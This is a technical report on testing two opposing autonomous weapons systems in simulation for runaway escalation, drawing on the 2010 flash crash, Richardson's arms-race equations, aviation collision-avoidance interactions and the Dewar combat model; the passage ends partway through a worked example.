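# Searching for Unstable Interactions Between Two Opposing Autonomous Weapons Systems

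## What is feared when two automatic weapons systems face each other

The US Department of Defense in 2012 defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Limited versions have existed since at least the 1980s in some air and missile defences, which have an automatic mode because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. This report considers what happens when the opposing system is also automatic, and observes and responds to what the first one does.

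People fear that two opposing automatic weapons systems could start a flash war, a rapid, unintended escalation in which the systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. This fear is based on a plausible mechanism and an analogy with financial markets. Nobody has observed a flash war, so testers who search for one in simulation have no recorded example to compare their results with.

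### How the argument runs

The fear is that a false alarm could start a real exchange of fire between two forces that are close together in a political crisis, each with systems set to answer an attack immediately. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes swarms of armed drones whose control software must react to signs of an attack within a split second, by evading or perhaps by firing before the enemy destroys them. Sun glint can look like a rocket flame, a drone can malfunction, or the other side may move abruptly for some other reason. Once one side fires in response, the other side's sensors register a real attack and its system fires back as its rules require, so the exchange can continue without any further error.

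Militaries have a reason to automate their responses even if they dislike the idea. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that his country would delegate lethal authority to machines only for actions too fast for humans to react to, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

A split-second exchange between automatic weapons would leave no time for the human checks that worked during the Cold War. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because he thought a first strike of only five missiles made no sense. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had minutes to decide, and he could draw on knowledge from outside the system,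 including his low opinion of new Soviet equipment. Altmann and Sauer point out that ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, which left time for double checks.

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, since an enemy who can predict a system's behaviour can exploit it. The engineers on each side therefore know only their own half of the combined system. Altmann and Sauer doubt that arms control could solve this problem. They argue that no state would let inspectors read the software that runs its weapons, and that even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspection.

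If an exchange between two states starts to escalate out of control, no common authority can order both to pause. Each side can restrain its own systems, but if it does so alone while under fire, it may lose them.

These authors agree on the mechanism but draw different conclusions from it. Scharre focuses mainly on accidents. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which applies to complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one passes to the next with little slack between them. The theory holds that rare accidents in such systems become inevitable over a long enough time, and that designers often cannot predict how often they will happen. An opponent makes this worse by adding parts that the designers have never seen. Altmann and Sauer argue more broadly that autonomous weapons will spread easily, feed an arms race and make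 crises less stable, and they conclude that states should ban them. However, they limit the escalation argument to cases where both sides have such weapons. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, asked a more conditional question in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk on the same work, he examined deterrence and escalation through these weapons' potential for greater operational speed and for less human control over battlefield choices.

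It is useful to separate speed from interaction, as one of Altmann and Sauer's civilian examples shows. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two vendors' pricing algorithms each took the other's price as input and nobody was watching. The climb took weeks, so machine speed did not cause it. Speed still matters because it determines whether a vendor who notices the problem can step in in time.

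Military experience offers only partial examples. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado after its automation misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the human operator accepted the classification. A day later, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it, killing no one. The second incident partly resembles the feared interaction, because a machine made a mistake and the other party responded understandably. However, one of the parties was human, both belonged to the same coalition, and the exchange ended after a single shot. CNAS credits human operators with preventing the Patriot accidents of that war from cascading into something much larger.

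### The stock market on 6 May 2010

The term "flash war" comes from the flash crash, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10 percent within minutes on a Thursday afternoon. US regulators traced its start to a single automated sell order in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. According to an excerpt from their report in Mother Jones (2010), the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, out of an intended 75,000 while prices fell rapidly. In those minutes, all fundamental sellers combined sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. High-frequency trading programs, which react in milliseconds, passed the contracts back and forth as prices fell.

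At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The halt came exactly at the contract's low for the day. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then rose. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the original sell algorithm kept running until 2:51, when the market was already rising. The recovery therefore began while the presumed trigger was still active, and the halt had interrupted the other participants' reactions to one another.

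How much of the crash the algorithms caused is still disputed. The regulators' report drew criticism, and in 2015 the US Justice Department indicted a London trader for manipulating the market with his own algorithms. An official at the futures regulator called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. Scharre cautiously concludes that automated trading at the very least made the fall worse. This claim is weaker than the popular account, in which machines crashed the market by themselves, but it is enough to support the analogy, because the fear about autonomous weapons is also more that they will escalate a conflict than that they will start one.

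The comparison holds in several ways that matter to a tester. Most of the trading rules were defensible on their own. Their owners did not know each other's rules, and the people nominally in charge were too slow to help. In *Preventing a flash war* (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, 2025), Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, two of whom have worked in finance, add that human investors made the fall worse by selling as prices dropped. They conclude that having a person in the loop on one side may only delay an escalation unless something also stops the other side.

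The market analogy fails when it comes to halting the interaction. Buyer and seller both had to trade through an exchange that could stop them, but a battlefield has no such venue. Scharre wrote in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that battlefields lack these fail-safes, and Brown, Gould and Hamilton agree that a circuit breaker depends on central control, which combat does not have. They propose a treaty that would build a common breaker into every side's systems, but admit that an aggressor might learn to stay just below its threshold. The military version would also be worse because prices can recover within the hour, whereas a sunk ship cannot. On the other hand, a trader can send thousands of sell orders because they have no physical weight, which is not true of missiles.

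### Objections

That last difference leads to the physical objection. Weapons have to travel to their targets and launchers run empty, so an exchange of fire cannot grow without limit the way a textbook's price can. Luisa Rodriguez, summarizing her 2025 interview with Scharre, writes that logistics constrain physical warfare while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed, so she expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI in cyber operations. The objection seems correct about how large an exchange could become, but it is a much weaker reason to think none would start. A short burst of fire between two nuclear powers could start an ordinary war that then continues at ordinary speed.

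A second doubt is political. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observes that many of the alarming scenarios require leaders and armed forces to act against their own interests. Leaders want to stay free to choose in a crisis. Militaries test their equipment and "want their systems to work", which gives them a reason not to deploy systems they cannot validate. His article is about nuclear weapons, where these motives are strongest. They probably carry less weight for a drone patrol or a ship's point defence, where automation is attractive because nobody has time to decide.

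One experiment supports the sceptics. For *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, ran two crisis games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players managed a confrontation with a nuclear-armed rival. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and the other did not. There was no statistically significant difference in the groups' choice of crisis strategy, and in both groups more than 60 percent of players combined several instruments, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. The result applies to experienced people who have time to talk. With 29 players only a large effect would have shown up, the rival's moves followed a script, and neither side had an automatic system that reacted to events. The games therefore did not test the flash-war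 mechanism, although they do count against the looser idea that the mere presence of AI on the other side makes human strategists reckless. CSIS also makes the reasonable complaint that the literature on AI and escalation consists of reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games, and that its hypotheses remain untested.

The most interesting objection to the argument about speed is that automation would give a leader more time to think, because software would detect and check a possible missile launch faster than people can. Horowitz makes this case, and Scharre accepts it too. It does not really contradict the flash-war argument, which is about the danger of automating the response, because a state could automate detection alone. Simulating two weapons systems cannot show whether states under pressure will keep detection and response separate, because that depends on their institutions.

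Recent statements leave the disagreement open. Scharre told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that large-scale machine warfare was several decades away and that militaries may reasonably use autonomous weapons in some settings. But he wanted people in charge of escalation, partly because "we don't know how our systems might interact with the enemy." *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists unanticipated escalation among the new risks of weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. *Hands on the Trigger*, an advocacy paper published by Americans for Responsible Innovation in spring 2026, treats autonomy itself as an old concern and the spread of modern machine learning into many more military uses as the urgent one. Horowitz thinks it is currently hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect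 nuclear stability.

### Testing one side against a stand-in for the other

It seems possible to reduce some of that ignorance by testing. If the fear is that two sets of rules will produce a sequence of actions neither designer intended, one can write down both sets, run them against each other many times, and check whether such a sequence occurs. Altmann and Sauer say that nobody could test or train for such interactions beforehand, and that nobody can foresee every outcome. They are surely right about foreseeing every outcome, but their claim about testing is too strong if it rules out partial tests, since a tester can learn something from one dangerous sequence without finding them all.

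The test is awkward because only one of the two systems is available. This is Blue, the system under test, and its owner can run the real software, or a faithful copy, as often as computing time allows. The other system, Red, belongs to an adversary, so the tester has to write a modelled opponent to stand in for it, using intelligence, doctrine, past behaviour and guesswork.

A test that leaves out Red's reactions would miss the instability it is meant to find. Suppose Blue and Red both follow this rule: whenever the other side's alert level rises, go one level above it. Both begin at level 0, and a faulty sensor shows Blue that Red has gone to 1. Blue goes to 2. Red, which had done nothing, sees this and goes to 3, Blue goes to 4, and they continue until both reach the top of the scale. If the same fault occurs with the same Blue software but a Red that always stays at 0, Blue rises to 2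 and stays there, and the test log shows one modest false alarm.

A simulator is a program that stores the state of the engagement (where things are, what each side has detected, and what each has left to use) and computes the next state from the current one and both sides' actions. A policy is the rule a system uses to turn observations into actions. Blue's policy is its actual software. Red's real policy is unknown, so the modelled opponent stands in for it. A disturbance is anything the tester allows to vary from run to run, such as a sensor error (like the faulty sensor in the example above), a late message, or an unexpected manoeuvre.

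Running the simulator with random disturbances is a slow way to find rare failures. Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a search method that learns over many runs which disturbances make the simulated system fail, and it favors the likelier ones. Almost any system will fail if a dozen sensors break at once, and knowing that is of little use to its owner, but a failure that needs only one slightly late message is worth finding. Engineers developed AST for aircraft collision avoidance, where both sides are trying to avoid each other, unlike two opposing weapons systems.

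Others have called for this kind of work. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. They ask for simulations of these interactions and studies of how well the simulations match real deployments. Brown, Gould and Hamilton want the Pentagon's AI office to build models of escalation and test circuit breakers in them.

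A preliminary search of the open literature, made in 2026 for planning purposes, found no study that searches for instability in a military engagement with automatic systems on both sides. The search was not a systematic review and could not reach classified work, so such a study may well exist. The closest published work uses other methods. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, for example, Leys constructs five scenarios in which autonomous weapons might change the course of a crisis between the United States and an adversary. Unlike scenarios written by hand, an automated search can find sequences of events that nobody had thought of, provided the simulator and the modelled opponent allow them to occur.

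## Defining an unstable interaction before searching for one

An automated search returns whatever meets its failure test, so a tester has to write that test before running the search. A program cannot check whether "the engagement got out of hand," and the phrase covers several different events. The two sides can respond to each other with larger and larger actions, each side can mistake the other's defensive moves for an attack, and an exchange can continue after its original trigger has ended. Each event needs its own measurement, and a run can contain one without the others.

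### Loop gain

Hammond and colleagues define a feedback loop as one in which a system's output becomes part of its input, which can amplify or dampen the system's behaviour. Loop gain is the factor by which an action has grown or shrunk after one round of response and counter-response, so it distinguishes amplification from dampening.

The two Amazon vendors whose book reached $23.7 million are a clear example because their pricing rules were so simple. Michael Eisen, a Berkeley biologist, worked out the rules from the listed prices and published them in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) quotes his account. Once a day, a vendor called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Both rules make commercial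 sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper, and Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and needed a margin because it would have to buy profnath's to fill an order.

The loop gain is the product of the two factors, about 1.268, so each round raised the price by about 27 percent and the price doubled about every three days. The published prices fit this well. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 when Eisen first looked. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) reports that he watched from 8 to 18 April, which allows ten daily rounds. Multiplying the higher price by 1.2684 ten times gives $23.7 million, which matches the peak price.

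If profnath had kept its price fixed, bordeebook would have gone 27 percent above it and stayed there. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, but the loop gain remained 1.27 for as long as both vendors kept their pricing rules. Returning to the earlier peak from $134.97 would have taken about 51 rounds, or seven weeks. A tester who checks only whether levels have returned to normal would miss the remaining instability.

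To measure loop gain in a simulator, a tester can run the same engagement twice with the same random numbers, but have Red do slightly more in the second run, by one unit of whatever the tester counts. The tester records how much more Blue does in response, and then how much more Red does in response to Blue. If Red's one extra unit leads Red to do another 1.2 units, the loop gain is 1.2.

A tester should compare the two runs, not just watch one of them grow. In the earlier example, each side goes one level above the other. The levels rise by two in every round, but one extra level from Red comes back as exactly one extra level, so the loop gain is 1. The rise is steady because each side keeps adding its own step and nothing in the loop shrinks a disturbance. A tester should therefore want a loop gain clearly below 1 and should not count a value of exactly 1 as a pass.

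### Richardson's equations

Real forces do not take neat turns, and each has reasons of its own to stand down. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, allowed for both in a model of arms races that he published in 1919:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the levels of arms of two countries, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. Smith (2020) explains the terms in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other. Richardson called a and b "fatigue" because they pull each side's arms level down in proportion to that level. The constants g and h are "grievance", a push that does not depend on what the other side does.

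The pair is stable when ab exceeds kl, or equivalently, when the loop gain is below 1. If Red holds its level one unit higher, Blue eventually settles k/a units higher. If Blue holds that increase, Red settles higher by l/b times Blue's increase. The loop gain is the product of these two ratios, kl/(ab).

In this example, a = b = 1 and g = h = 0.1. Without any interaction (k = l = 0), each side settles at 0.1. With k = l = 0.9, both settle at 1.0, ten times as high, because each increase on one side leads the other to increase by nine-tenths as much, and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. With k = l = 1.1, both levels grow without limit, even when they start at zero.

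| Time | No interaction | k = l = 0.9 | k = l = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 19.09 |

At time 1 the stable and unstable pairs are almost indistinguishable, so a tester who stops the simulation early cannot tell them apart by their levels. The stable pair may also be unacceptable. If the tester's failure limit is 0.5, the interaction makes that pair fail too. Smith similarly distinguishes the stability of the equations from strategic stability, which can mean many other things.

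Smith notes that three countries can also be unstable together even when every pair is stable. If each side has restraint a = 1 and a reaction of 0.6 to each of the others, any two sides are stable, but with all three present, each side's combined reaction is 1.2, which exceeds its restraint, and the levels grow.

Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". That description fits automatic systems better than it fits governments. Smith reports that surveys of this literature find limited evidence for stable equations of this kind in military spending. India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 were among the better cases, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. The equations are useful here as a definition of instability, but a tester has no grounds for treating them as a forecast of what Red will do. They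 also don't specify what x and y measure, so the tester has to choose a unit, such as alert level, before a loop gain is meaningful.

### What delays and thresholds change

Delay can make a stable pair unstable, but it depends on what is late. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, put the same delay τ into both the reaction and the restraint, so that each side responds to old information about the other and about itself. They prove that a pair with ab above kl stays stable only while τ is below

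π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)].

For a = b = 1 and k = l = 0.9, ab − kl is 0.19, the square root is 1.8, and the limit is about 0.83 time units. One time unit is the time in which a side on its own would lose about 63 percent of any excess. If the delay exceeds the limit, the two sides start to swing, one up while the other is down, because each keeps cutting back or building up after the reason has passed. Lengthening the delay further does not restore stability. Faria and Martynyuk found that an earlier analysis by Hill had set the limit three times too high, so it is a good idea to check any such formula against a simulation.

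The result changes if each side corrects its own level immediately and only its information about the other side is late. Then no delay can destabilise a pair with ab greater than kl, because arriving late does not make a signal larger. If the pair is already unstable, the delay slows the growth. With k = l = 1.1, a delay of one time unit cuts the growth rate from 10 percent per time unit to just under 5. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that there is a reaction time beyond which peace is impossible even if both sides want it, but this holds only if each side's correction of its own level is late too. For a tester, a slow order to stand down, which delays that correction, is therefore a different disturbance from a slow radar report, which delays only information about the other side.

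The size of the disturbance also matters. In the nonlinear version of their model, Faria and Martynyuk find that the swings that occur when the delay is near the limit can settle into a steady cycle or be unstable. If they are unstable, a pair can recover from a small shock but run away after a large one, even with a delay slightly under the limit. Varma, in *Effect of Grievance on the Dynamics of Arms Race*, added memory by letting each nation react to its adversary's whole past conduct, and also found oscillations, some of which never died out.

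Thresholds are a more basic difficulty, because weapons rules contain many of them. A system may ignore a contact until some score passes a limit and then respond at full strength. Suppose each side ignores any move of size 3 or less and answers a larger one with a move twice its size. A move of size 1 gets no reply, so the measured loop gain is 0. If one side makes a move of size 4, the other answers with 8 and the first then answers with 16, so the loop gain is 4. The tester therefore has to measure loop gain with disturbances of several sizes and from several starting levels. Hammond and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for an abrupt change like this, set off by a small outside change.

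Upper limits can mislead in the opposite direction. When both sides have reached the top of the scale, the measured loop gain is 0, but only because neither side can escalate further.

### Mutual misreading

Mutual misreading means that each side mistakes the other's defensive or accidental act for a hostile one and responds to it. Nobody can confirm this during a real crisis, because neither side knows what the other intended. In a simulator, the tester wrote Red's rules and can log whether each action came from a decision to attack, a response to a perceived threat, or a fault. The tester then compares this log with what Blue's software estimated at the same moment.

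Suppose Blue assigns a probability of 0.9 to an attack by Red and responds, but Red's move is logged as a reaction to something Blue did earlier. Blue has misread Red, and the misreading is mutual if Red makes the same mistake about Blue's response.

The log should record acts separately from intentions. In Altmann and Sauer's example, one side's system mistakes a sun glint for a rocket flame and fires. The side that comes under fire is wrong only if its software concludes that the enemy chose to attack. Better sensors would prevent the first mistake but not the second.

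Misreadings can also become true. Once either side has decided to attack, the other's estimate that it faces an attack is correct, so averaging accuracy over the whole run would make both systems look well informed. The tester should instead count the errors made before the first deliberate attack. Rerunning the engagement with Blue given its opponent's true intention in place of its estimate would also help show whether the misreading caused the escalation. If Blue responds in the same way, it did not, and the fault is in Blue's response rule.

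This measurement is harder when the software has no explicit estimate of intent, as when a neural network turns sensor data directly into actions. The tester can then say only that Blue responded to a harmless move the way it responds to an attack. The "truth" about Red also always describes the modelled opponent, and the real Red may make the same move with a different intent.

### Runaway sequences

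A runaway sequence is a chain of responses that keeps growing after its original trigger has ended. To test for one, the tester ends the trigger partway through the run and lets both sides carry on.

In the earlier example with the faulty sensor, neither side escalates if the tester repairs the sensor before Blue reacts. If the tester repairs it after Blue has gone to level 2, Red still goes to level 3, and Blue's repaired sensor correctly detects the increase. Both sides then continue to the highest level, even though every instrument is working properly.

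The test has to look for growth, since levels in a stable system also take time to fall. In Richardson's stable pair, with k = l = 0.9, removing g and h once both sides have settled at 1.0 makes the levels halve about every seven time units. With k = l = 1.1, the levels keep doubling about every seven time units after the same constants are removed. One time unit after the change, a tester would find high levels in both cases. The tester should decide beforehand how long to watch and how much further growth counts, and should count reaching the top of the scale as growth.

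Ending the trigger is not the only way to stop a sequence, as the five-second trading halt in the flash crash showed.

### Replaying the run with one side frozen

Growth alone does not show that the two sides are driving each other. Smith points out that exponential growth in arms can come from purely internal causes in each country, such as a military-industrial complex, or from both countries responding to a third. Similarly, if both sides in a simulator raise their alert on a timetable or receive the same false warning, their alert levels rise together although neither reacts to the other.

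An interaction failure is a failure that disappears when either side stops reacting to the other. The tester can check for this by freezing one side, which means replacing its live decisions with a recording. The choice of recording is critical. If the tester records Blue in the failing run and replays it with the same disturbances, a live Red receives exactly the same inputs and does exactly the same things. The failure comes back and the tester has learned nothing. The recording has to come from a run without the trigger, so the test takes four runs:

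1. Remove the trigger, let both sides react, and record what each does.
2. Restore the trigger and let both sides react.
3. Keep the trigger, but make Red repeat its recorded actions while Blue reacts.
4. Keep the trigger and let Blue make its first mistaken move. From then on make Blue repeat its recorded actions while Red reacts.

If the second run fails and the third and fourth do not, the tester has found an interaction failure. The faulty-sensor example qualifies because Blue stops at 2 when Red is frozen, and Red stops at 3 when Blue is frozen after its mistake.

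Blue makes its first move in the fourth run because a completely frozen Blue would not respond to the false alarm, and Red would have nothing to react to. If the trigger acts on Red, the roles are reversed. A frozen side also cannot dodge and may have an accident that did not occur in the original run, so only the failure under investigation should count.

Civil aviation has a well-studied case of two rules that are each sensible alone but dangerous together. Large passenger aircraft carry TCAS, a system that tells the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Some drone systems only advise turning left or right. *Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories* (Londner, 2015) describes a crewed aircraft descending towards a drone that is climbing slowly near its maximum altitude. TCAS tells the crew to keep descending and pass below the drone. At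 about the same time, the drone's system tells it to turn. The drone cannot turn and keep climbing so close to its maximum altitude, so it descends, and both aircraft are now descending.

If the drone is frozen, it keeps climbing slowly and the two aircraft cross safely. The result of freezing the crewed aircraft depends on what it would have done without TCAS. If it would have levelled off, the drone's descent would have widened the gap, so the danger came from the combination. If it would have kept descending, the drone's manoeuvre could have been enough to bring the two together, and this would not count as an interaction failure under the test.

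Londner, who works at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, simulated several million encounters drawn from a model of US radar data and deliberately made them hard. The drone ignored its advice to turn and instead changed its vertical speed towards the path the crewed aircraft intended to take. To find that path, Londner first simulated the crewed aircraft against an intruder with no avoidance system. These baseline runs come close to freezing the drone, although the drone had tighter limits on its vertical speed than the intruder did. In these runs, TCAS reduced the risk of a near collision to 3.0 percent of what it would have been without any advice, and a planned successor, ACAS Xa, reduced it to 1.4 percent. When the drone changed its vertical speed by more than 500 feet per minute, the risk rose above these baselines. When the drone turned as advised, the risk fell below them in all but one combination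 of settings.

The danger depended on timing. TCAS gave its advice an average of 7.0 seconds after the most agile drone's system did, but only 2.7 seconds after it in encounters that ended in a near collision. TCAS relies heavily on a projection of the other aircraft's vertical path. If the drone changes course well before TCAS gives its advice, the projection accounts for the change. If it changes course much later, the aircraft have usually passed each other. If it changes course between those times, TCAS acts on a path the drone is no longer following. This error can occur without any hostility, and a tester can measure it as the gap between projected and actual altitude.

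Londner also tried a remedy that stopped the drone from climbing or descending in a way that conflicted with the crewed aircraft's advice, and it brought the risk below the baselines in every setting. The remedy works because both aircraft are meant to avoid a collision and one of them will give way. Neither condition is assured with two hostile systems, so the remedy and the measured risks do not carry over to them. However, two reasonable rules can probably also combine badly within a few seconds when the systems are hostile.

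### The alert ladder

The alert ladder is a model of escalation small enough to solve by hand, so a tester can compare later sampling estimates with an exact answer. The two sides share one alert level, from 0 (calm) to 5 (sustained fire). The run starts at level 1, after a false alarm by Blue. Red decides at levels 1 and 3, and Blue decides at levels 2 and 4. The deciding side raises the level by one with probability pR for Red or pB for Blue, and otherwise lowers it by one. The run ends at 0 or 5.

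Mathematicians call this a birth-death chain with absorbing ends. Virtual Laboratories' *The Birth-Death Chain* defines a birth-death chain as one in which each step moves the state up by one, down by one or not at all, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Once the chain reaches an absorbing end, it never leaves. On the ladder, the level changes at every step until it reaches an end.

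The model leaves out a lot. Both sides know the true level, neither remembers how the level was reached, and they take turns, so delay plays no part. But a run can reach sustained fire on the ladder only if both sides raise the level. To reach level 5, the level has to rise from each of levels 1 to 4 at least once, and each side controls two of those rises.

Write H(i) for the chance of reaching 5 before 0 from level i. Then H(0) = 0 and H(5) = 1. At a level where the decider raises with probability p,

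H(i) = p·H(i+1) + (1 − p)·H(i−1).

Rearranging this gives

H(i+1) − H(i) = [(1 − p)/p] × [H(i) − H(i−1)].

So the gain in H from one level to the next is the previous gain times (1 − p)/p, the odds that the decider lowers the level. Call these odds r = (1 − pR)/pR for Red and b = (1 − pB)/pB for Blue (this b has nothing to do with Richardson's). The step from 0 to 1 adds H(1). Red decides at level 1, so the step from 1 to 2 adds r·H(1). Blue decides at level 2, so the step from 2 to 3 adds rb·H(1). The last two steps add r²b·H(1) and r²b²·H(1) in the same way. Together the five steps go from H(0) = 0 to H(5) = 1, which means that

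H(1) × (1 + r + rb + r²b + r²b²) = 1,

and the chance of sustained fire after the false alarm is

H(1) = 1/(1 + r + rb + r²b + r²b²).

If pR = pB = 0.2, each side lowers the level four times out of five, so r = b = 4. The denominator is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341, so the chance is 1 in 341, or about 0.3 percent.

Four runs in five end at Red's first decision. Each decision lowers the level by 0.6 on average, so both rules look calming to anyone who examines their typical behaviour. The most direct route to sustained fire is four raises in a row, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. Slightly more than half of the runs that reach sustained fire take this route. In the rest, the level drops at least once on the way up, so a tester who discarded every run in which the level had dropped would miss nearly half of the failures.

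## Building a two-sided simulator and ruling out its own instabilities

The alert ladder is easy to solve because both sides know the true level and take turns. A simulator that runs Blue's real software can't assume either, which makes it complicated enough to cause escalations of its own. An automated search will find these as easily as those caused by the two sides' rules, so the tester needs a way to tell them apart.

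### Two complete loops

In *The Base of Sand Problem*, a RAND white paper, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) call a simulation closed if it runs to the end without human players. They note that a few war-gaming programs can run this way once decision models replace the players. A two-sided simulator is a closed simulation in which Blue's decision model is Blue's own software and Red's is a model of the opponent.

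Each side needs a complete loop. Its sensors report part of what is happening, its software estimates what the reports mean, its policy picks an action, and the action changes the true state that both sides then observe. Red's loop needs the sensing and estimation steps even though nobody has Red's actual sensor software. If Red's policy read the true state directly, Red could never misread Blue, so mutual misreading could not occur in any run.

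The two sides also need separate views of the same event. Suppose a Blue drone swerves to avoid a bird, and Blue's log records an avoidance manoeuvre. Red's sensor detects the swerve half a second later and gets its direction wrong, and Red's software estimates a 0.6 probability of an attack. If the program adds sensor error only once and gives both sides the same picture, both will always have the same errors.

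Every stage needs its own delay, which the tester should set in seconds rather than simulation steps. A stand-down order and a radar report need separate delays because lateness affects stability differently for each.

At each decision the program should log the true state, what each side's sensors reported, what each side believed, and what it did. It should also draw random numbers from a separate stream for each source of chance, because the replay test compares runs that use the same random numbers. If Blue's sensors and Red's policy share one stream, freezing Red shifts every later number that Blue's sensors draw, and the runs differ for a reason unrelated to Red's reactions. A library routine that shuffles a list with its own unseeded random numbers also makes the runs differ.

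### How a program can create or hide a loop

Most simulators advance in fixed time steps and treat conditions as constant within each one. Take the stable Richardson pair from earlier, with a = b = 1 and k = l = 0.9. Any gap between the two sides' levels shrinks at a rate of 1.9 per time unit, and a simple program multiplies the gap by 1 − 1.9h in every step of length h. With h = 0.1, the gap shrinks smoothly. With h = 1.2, the factor is −1.28, so the gap changes sign and grows by 28 percent each step. The simulation then produces a growing oscillation that is absent from the equations.

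A long time step can also hide an unstable loop. Suppose each round of response and counter-response takes 0.2 seconds and has a loop gain of 1.2. Over ten seconds, 50 rounds multiply the first action by about 9,100. A simulator that allows only one round per second runs ten rounds in that time and multiplies the first action by about 6.

The order of updates can matter even more. Suppose each side matches the other's alert level, and a fault has put Blue at 1 while Red is at 0. If both act on the other's level from the previous step, they swap levels forever. If Blue updates first, it drops to 0 and the alert ends. If Red updates first, both stay at 1 permanently. The same two rules can therefore produce endless oscillation, calm, or a lasting alert, depending on an update order that is part of the simulator's code and doesn't represent anything about either side.

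A better design lets both sides decide based on the simulation's state at the same moment, then applies both actions together. An event-driven simulator goes further by giving each report, decision and action its own time, although it still needs a rule for events that occur at the same time.

Rounding matters most at thresholds. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 three times gives slightly more than 0.3, so a rule that responds to any threat score above 0.3 will respond to a score that should be exactly 0.3. Palmore (1997) names computer arithmetic and the timing of threshold crossings as two causes of instability in combat simulations. His example is Patriot missile software, in which tiny timing errors accumulated into gross errors in detection and ranging. If Blue's own software has such an error, the tester should leave it in, because the real system will make it too.

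### The Dewar model

The best-studied example of these problems is a very small combat model. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) used it in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* to show that basing decisions to call reinforcements on the state of the battle can make a model chaotic, meaning that two runs that start almost identically soon lose all resemblance. The results can also be non-monotonic, meaning that a side does worse after gaining strength.

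The model treats Blue and Red with the same mathematics. Every Blue parameter has a Red counterpart, and only the values differ. Losses follow Lanchester's square law, in which each side loses soldiers in proportion to the number of opponents currently shooting at it. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay also set the law out for two adversaries called Blue and Red. Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives Dewar's values:

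B(n+1) = B(n) − R(n)/2048

R(n+1) = R(n) − B(n)/512

A Blue soldier is four times as effective as a Red one, but Red needs only twice as many soldiers to match Blue. This follows from the square law, so called because a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers: doubling them doubles both its fire and the losses it can absorb.

Each side then follows threshold rules:

| Decision | Blue | Red |
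|---|---|---|
| Call 300 reinforcements | R/B is 4 or more, or Blue is below 80% of its starting force | R/B is 2.5 or less, or Red is below 80% of its starting force |
| Withdraw and lose | R/B is 10 or more, or Blue is below 70% of its starting force | R/B is 1.5 or less, or Red is below 70% of its starting force |

Each side can call five blocks of reinforcements, which arrive 70 steps after the call. In every step, the program makes the reinforcement decisions, then makes the withdrawal decisions, then subtracts the losses.

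When 350 Blue soldiers face 875 Red, the ratio is exactly 2.5, so Red calls for reinforcements immediately and has 300 more soldiers at step 70. Under the heavier fire, Blue falls below its own reinforcement threshold of 280 at step 146. Its reinforcements are due at step 216, but Blue falls below 245 at step 213 and withdraws, so Red wins.

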